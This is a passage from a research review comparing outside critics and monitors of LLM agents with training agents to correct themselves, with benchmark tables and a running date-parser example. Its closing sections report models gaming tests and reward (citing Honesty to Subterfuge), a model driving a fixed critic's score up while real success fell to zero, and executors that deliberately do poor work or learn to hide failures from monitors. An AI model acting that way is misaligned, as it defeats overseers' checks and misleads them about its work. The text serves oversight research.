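| Critic that inspects the environment | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model chooses the next action | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Agent reflects on its progress | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |

The critic helped in every setting, about as much as the stronger model did, but its gain on AppWorld during the run was close to zero. Some of the gains from rewinding come from the second attempt alone. On ALFWorld, a program that rewound and restarted runs without any message gained 4.6 points, compared with 5.6 for the critic.

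The note of past failures did better than inspection in all six comparisons. The advisor that read it was the same model as the agent, with no extra training and no access to the applications. A note like this gives a supervisor some of what Caddie's critic gets from training, and a developer can provide one to a commercial model whose weights are closed.

These results probably understate how much inspection could help a strong supervisor. The critic was the same model as the agent, so it was likely to overlook the same things. With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, the critic averaged 1.06 model calls per consultation. Looking something up and using the result takes at least two calls, so the critic must usually have given its verdict without looking anything up.

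The experiment also doesn't test whether inspecting the environment can make up for not seeing the agent's reasoning, because the critic could read that reasoning along with the agent's actions. A fair test would show the critic only the actions, with and without permission to inspect the environment.

Inspection accounts for a small share of the tokens used by stepping in. On AppWorld, a consultation used about 6,300 tokens with Gemma and 20,100 with Qwen, or 11% and 19% of the total. Most of the total came from the extra steps the agent took afterwards.

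Li and colleagues also found that help often works best before the mistake. In the failed AppWorld runs that help could rescue, it was most effective in the middle of the run, while the first step that a judge model marked as wrong usually came in the last third. A supervisor that can read the trace may therefore find the exact sentence where a run went wrong and still give its advice too late.

### What each substitute would do for the date parser

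With training, a supervisor could learn to question the date-parser run without reading the sentence about UTC. After enough practice runs in which an executor filled in missing information and submitted as soon as the tests passed, the supervisor would learn to ask where the information came from, even without knowing whether this executor had guessed.

This only works if the practice runs have a grader that catches such mistakes. Suppose Caddie's training program graded the date parser with the same twelve tests. All 16 copies might pass, including those where the executor never checked the time zones. The program would then discard the group, and the critic would learn nothing from it. If advice to check time zones made a few copies run out of budget and fail, training would even discourage that advice.

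Training can't supply the fact about Tokyo either. Koyluoglu found that an advisor learns rules that apply to many tasks, such as which remedy suits which failure, but that a fact specific to one task helps only if the advisor can read it in the task. Training could teach an advisor to check the time zone of any date without an offset, but someone would still have to look up Tokyo's setting.

A supervisor with access to the office settings could look up the time zone and see the error for itself, so it would not need the missing trace to judge the repair. But it would still have to suspect a time zone problem before opening that file, and the trace would have shown it where to look. Experience with similar failures could also show it where to look, so access and experience should work better together than separately.

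In the earlier example of 100 runs, the tool logs exposed 15 of the 20 faulty runs, and the traces exposed 3 more. Training could help a real supervisor find all 15 from the logs, but not identify the other 5 individually. Inspecting the environment could expose all 20 if it contains the relevant facts, compared with 18 from the logs and traces together.

An advisor can recommend the same check in every run without knowing which ones are faulty. That could rescue some of the 5 runs that a monitor would miss, but it would also interrupt the 80 sound ones. When Li and colleagues intervened at a random point in AppWorld runs that would have succeeded, every kind of help lowered the average success rate, by up to 14 points with Gemma and 32 with Qwen. A narrow request to confirm one assumption might do less damage than a new plan, but they didn't test that.

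Neither substitute shows what the executor knew or intended on a particular run. The supervisor can tell from the office settings that the date parser is wrong, but not whether the executor knew it was guessing. This makes little difference to repairing the function, but it matters when a supervisor suspects that an executor has deliberately done poor work. With practice, the supervisor might learn how often a given model does this, but it still couldn't tell which of two identical-looking runs was the dishonest one.

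## Can supervision match a model trained to steer itself?

In the closest published comparison, training a small critic and training the executor led to almost the same success rate on one kind of search question, and doing both worked better than either alone. Other experiments suggest that training can give the executor much of the benefit of a critic, but a trained executor often still gains from a live one.

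### What models could do with prompting alone

Early attempts at self-correction often made answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

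GPT-4 did improve, to 97.5%, when a program that knew the right answers stopped the revisions as soon as one was correct. The models could sometimes find a better answer, but they couldn't tell when to keep a good one. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this kind of help, which isn't available on a real task.

Part of the problem was where the mistake appeared. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and tested 14 models without reasoning training. The *blind spot* is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own text:

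$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%, close to the average of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89%, so the models often could have corrected themselves but didn't. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that open-weight models often corrected errors planted in their reasoning, even without training in long reasoning.

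Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several ordinary sets of training conversations, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76%. Current reasoning models learn from a lot of text containing corrections, so GPT-4's results from 2023 are a poor guide to what these models can do.

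### Rewards for revisions and retries

A simple way to train self-correction is to reward the revised answer. SCoRe, the method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the model two turns. The model answers, reads a message that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. It isn't told whether there is an error, so it has to judge that for itself. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a version in which each attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

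A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns tends to correct almost nothing, because it can earn both rewards by getting the first answer right and repeating it. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus for revisions that turn a wrong answer into a right one. Over ten attempts at each mathematics problem, the untrained model never did better than on its first attempt, while the trained model improved slightly after its second attempt and then levelled off.

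For agents, developers can use failed runs. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes one such method:

1. The agent attempts a task and fails.
2. The same model reads the failed run and the verdict, and writes a reflection on what went wrong.
3. It tries the task again with the reflection in its prompt.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, the model trains on that attempt with the reflection removed.

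Removing the reflection teaches the model to act as if it had already learned the lesson. Reflections can also make it easier to collect successful runs. In *RMSWeb* (2026), a web agent retried tasks it had failed under a teacher's guidance. With reflections, 33.6% of the tasks had produced two successful runs by the fifth round, compared with 20.9% without.

Rewards for the final result can penalize behaviour that developers want. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) explains that an agent might make a bad tool call, recover with a good one and then fail for some other reason. Training then discourages the recovery along with the mistake. Retries can cause the opposite error, where a successful second attempt leads training to reward the earlier mistake. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) avoids this by finding the step where the first attempt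 went wrong and not rewarding that step or the rest of the first attempt for the later success. It also rewards a reflection only if the retry succeeds. The training improved first attempts as well as retries.

These methods mostly teach a model to recover between attempts. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) comes closer to steering during a task. It trains an agent to estimate its own progress from the outcomes of its finished runs, and the agent then uses those estimates while it works.

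Like critic training, these methods would not help with the date parser if the twelve tests supplied the reward, because the run passes them.

### Building a critic's guidance into the executor

A critic can also help during training and then be removed. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both solver and critic. When the solver fails, the critic reads the run and writes a critique, and the solver tries again. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the retry succeeds.

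The solver then has to learn from the successful retry without becoming dependent on critiques. Lin and colleagues remove the critique $c$ from the prompt and give each token $y_t$ of the retry a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the task, $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token, and $\pi$ is the probability the solver gives the token. If a token has a probability of 60% with the critique and 6% without it, its weight is 0.1 and the solver learns little from it. The weights rose during training, as more of the critic's guidance matched what the solver might have done without it. Removing the weights lowered the average score across the test sets from 69.8% to 67.8%.

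The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training. GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning from task success. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that also trains on critiques. The last row averages four sets of questions that the agent answers by searching.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL | Gemini 3 Flash, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 38.0% | 82.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 97.0% |
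| WebShop | 2.0% | 71.5% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 53.0% |
| Search questions | 25.0% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 58.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. On the paper's own average, which also includes WebShop's partial-credit score, ICRL beat GRPO by 5.0 points with this model and by 7.8 with a 4B model. It beat Critique-GRPO by only 1.2 and 1.1 points, respectively. Critiques clearly help in training, but the evidence for ICRL's way of using them is weaker.

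The last column gives a rough idea of how far training can take a small model. By the same formula used for supervision, training recovered 89% of the gap on ALFWorld, 145% on WebShop and 38% on the search questions. ALFWorld's household chores and WebShop's simulated shop have routines that an 8B model can learn, while the search questions vary more.

*On-policy critique distillation*, the training method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, also removes the critic at the end. The model answers, a critic comments, and the model revises. The method keeps only comments that pass a relevance check and lead to a correct revision. It then trains the model to give each token of its original answer the same probability without the comment as it would with the comment in view.

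This raised the accuracy of Phi-4, a 14B model, on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. The critics were weaker than the models they trained, and neither task involved an agent, so the results don't show how much a strong critic could teach an agent this way.

A critic used in training can have information that no supervisor would have on a real task. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, the critic reads a reference solution before it comments on each step. Training the solver to write critiques can also help it directly. *Critique-Coder* (2025) added this training to ordinary reinforcement learning and gained 2.4 points on a coding benchmark, but training only on critiques did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

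### Training the critic or training the executor

Polezhaev and colleagues trained both the critic and the executor on MuSiQue. They first trained a 4B critic on the outcomes of runs that continued after its advice. They next trained the 4B executor directly on task success until it stopped improving, then trained a new critic for that executor.

| Set-up | 20 supplied passages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
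| Untrained executor | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Untrained executor with a trained critic | 46.9% | 21.1% |
| Trained executor | 49.7% | 19.7% |
| Trained executor with a critic trained for the original executor | 51.7% | 24.4% |
| Trained executor with a critic trained for it | 63.6% | 23.4% |

With the supplied passages, training the executor gained 28 points and adding a trained critic gained 25. The 2.8-point difference is within the uncertainty of about three points on each figure. Doing both gained 42 points, which is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two overlap somewhat.

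On Wikipedia, the critic did slightly better than executor training. The critic had an advantage, though, because it had trained on Wikipedia searches, while the executor had trained only on supplied passages.

This is good evidence that a trained critic can rival training the executor itself, but only in a narrow setting. It covers one small model and one family of questions. The critic was also the same size as the executor, so the help did not come from a stronger model. The much larger Kimi K3, which was not trained as a critic, had helped the same executor far less.

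The two set-ups also used different amounts of compute. The critic trained for 2,000 steps on groups of 16 continued runs, and the executor for 1,120 steps on groups of 8 attempts. At run time, the trained executor works alone, while the set-up with a critic needs a second model that can write up to three critiques of 512 tokens each. The executor's own turns have a limit of 128 tokens.

The executor's training rewarded only success, not noticing or fixing mistakes, so the executor may have learned to make fewer mistakes rather than to correct them. Training aimed at self-correction might have done better, although ICRL's results suggest a gain of several points, not tens. Polezhaev and colleagues designed their critic partly for executors that a developer can't train, and they don't claim that training a critic is better than training the executor.

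### What a live critic still adds

Lin and colleagues tested their trained 8B solver with different critics. Alone, it succeeded in 90.5% of ALFWorld runs. It reached 95.0% when it acted as its own critic, 94.5% with a separate 32B critic and 95.0% with a 20B one. On WebShop, the figure rose from 76.0% without a critic to between 78.5% and 80.0% with one.

So a critic still helped the solver after training. But the larger critics helped almost no more than the solver's own critic, which wrote about 57 tokens per critique on ALFWorld, compared with 527 for the 32B model. In training, the critic gave feedback only after a failure. If the test worked the same way, part of the gain came from the signal that the first attempt had failed and from having another attempt.

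*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares critics more directly. Its critic reads each action and its result, then scores the step from 0 to 10. If the score is too low, the program rewinds the environment and the critic model writes a replacement action. This is stronger than advice because the executor can't ignore it. The executor was Qwen3-8B. Frames and WebWalkerQA are sets of web-search questions. The last row shows the executor working alone after training on runs that the critic had corrected.

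| Critic | Frames | WebWalkerQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 18.6% | 47.1% |
| The executor itself | 38.8% | 21.2% | 69.2% |
| A 30B model from the same family | 37.5% | 21.3% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2% | 21.0% | 64.6% |
| None, after training | 46.4% | 23.0% | 59.0% |

On ALFWorld, the executor was a better critic of itself than either of the larger models. DeepSeek-V3 was the best critic on Frames, by 2.4 points, and the three were about equal on WebWalkerQA. Most of the benefit seems to come from catching a bad step before its results mislead the agent further, whichever model catches it. This fits the results for SAG, in which the agent always follows its critic. A weak critic did nearly as well there as a strong one.

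The results in the last row are mixed on whether training can replace a live critic. On ALFWorld, training kept only about half of the gain from self-critique. On the search questions, the trained executor beat every untrained executor with a critic, but it had an advantage there because its training began with examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written.

The instruction-following test in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* allows a similar comparison. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with a live critic and to 68.7% after distillation. The distilled model kept about two-thirds of the gain without needing a critic or a second answer. The comparison is only approximate, because the critic in the training experiment had received extra training and 68.7% is the best of many checkpoints.

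### Stronger models can be worse teachers

Developers also train agents to imitate a stronger model's runs. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected 8,100 successful runs on the same command-line tasks from each of four models and trained two smaller models on each set. The smaller models did worst when trained on runs from the best of the four agents. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

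| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often each teacher inspected the relevant file or folder before acting. DeepSeek did so before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude. Claude finished in about half as many turns, perhaps because it could infer what DeepSeek had to look up. A student that copies only the shorter runs learns to skip checks it still needs.

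Two further tests support this explanation. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2% when its training skipped the turns in which DeepSeek made relevant inspections, but only to 19.1% when it skipped the same number of random turns. The student also learned slightly more from 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs than from Claude's 8,100 successful runs.

A strong model might repair the date parser correctly because it happened to recognize the log format. A weaker student would then see only an edit with no check before it. If the strong model opened the office settings first, its run would show the student what to check before editing.

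This result concerns imitation, not live advice. An advisor can tell a weak executor to make a check that the advisor wouldn't need itself.

### Access to the reasoning is not enough

The main argument for self-steering is that the model can read all of its own reasoning, which gives it an advantage over an outside supervisor. But the blind spot Tsui described shows that a model can still build on an error in text it can read. Models also rated their own failing patches more leniently in the response that produced them than in a new conversation.

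Self-steering should also avoid the uptake problem, which was the main cause of more than half of ARIA's remaining failures on software tasks. When training has changed how a model acts, there is no separate message for it to ignore. But a model that criticizes its own work during a run can still fail to act on the criticism. For example, Haiku 5.5 sometimes named a defect in a patch and then approved the patch anyway.

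Training could also teach an agent to make better use of advice while keeping the supervisor. *SWE-Protégé* (Kon and colleagues, 2026) trains a small software agent to seek an expert's help and act on it. Such an agent learns to recognize when it is stuck, as a self-steering model must, but it can still draw on a stronger model's knowledge.

### What an outside supervisor brings

An outside supervisor may know things the executor doesn't. This is useful because a model that rechecks its own work finds few of its real mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge to see the problem. These were older models without reasoning training, so current models probably fix a larger share.

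Recent models also benefit a great deal from outside information. *DecompGym* (2026) had models design algorithms that break large planning problems into smaller ones. In 119 cases where the first attempt failed, models solved 94 when they retried with a judge's explanation and 67 when they started afresh. The judge often objected that a model had claimed its solution was optimal without proving it, and models that started afresh tended to repeat the claim. Models that received the explanation also had the earlier code, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference.

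Reflection without such an explanation can help much less. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), agents retried questions they had got wrong. From the second to the fourth attempt, agents given their own reflections to read were one or two points ahead of agents that simply tried again. By the fifth, the agents with reflections had solved 49% and the others 50%.

A related advantage of using a second model is that two different models are less likely to overlook the same fact than one model reading its own work twice. ProCeedRL offers little support for this, since the outside critics did no better than the executor on two of the three benchmarks, but those critics were judging individual steps in familiar kinds of task. The case is probably stronger for mistakes like the date parser's, where one model may know that offices often log in local time and the other may not think of it.

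Advice can also leave a record in the transcript, so a later reviewer can see what the advisor warned about and whether the executor responded. Self-steering training tends to remove this evidence. ICRL and the retry methods deliberately delete the critique or reflection, so the trained model may avoid a mistake without writing down that it considered one. An advisor doesn't guarantee a readable record either, since Anthropic encrypts the advice from its newer Opus models.

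The last claimed advantage of supervision, that it needs no retraining, holds for a general-purpose advisor like the one ARIA consults, but less so for a trained critic. After Polezhaev and colleagues trained the executor, their original critic added only 2.0 points on the supplied passages, while a critic trained for the new executor added 13.9. Self-steering has the same drawback, since a developer has to repeat the training for each new model.

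### Equal success does not mean equal trust

Two systems can complete the same share of tasks and still differ in how safely an operator can rely on them. Suppose self-steering reduces faulty runs from 200 to 80 per 1,000. The model had a chance to correct those 80 and submitted them anyway, so it would probably find few of them if asked to check again. An outside monitor that caught half would leave 40 undetected. It might catch less than its usual share, because the model would already have corrected the easy mistakes.

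Self-correction also depends on the model's goal. A model that has learned to pass tests will correct itself towards passing them, even by gaming them. If it knows that it is cheating, it won't treat the cheating as a mistake to correct. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that repeated reflection on automated feedback can lead otherwise honest models to exploit flaws in their reward. Such a model may get better at finding those flaws as it gets better at steering itself.

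A supervisor is not necessarily a better check, especially if developers have trained the model to satisfy it. In one experiment in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a model trained to raise its score from a fixed critic. The score rose from about 3 to over 80, while the share of attempts that actually succeeded fell from 78% to 0%. Continuing to train the critic on the model's latest attempts prevented the collapse. The training followed the critic's internal calculations directly, which probably made its weaknesses unusually easy to exploit. The critic also gave scores rather than advice.

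A developer who uses one critic to train the executor would therefore be wise to keep a different supervisor for checking the finished model. The second supervisor might add little to the success rate. Its main value would be finding failures that the executor has learned to overlook or hide.
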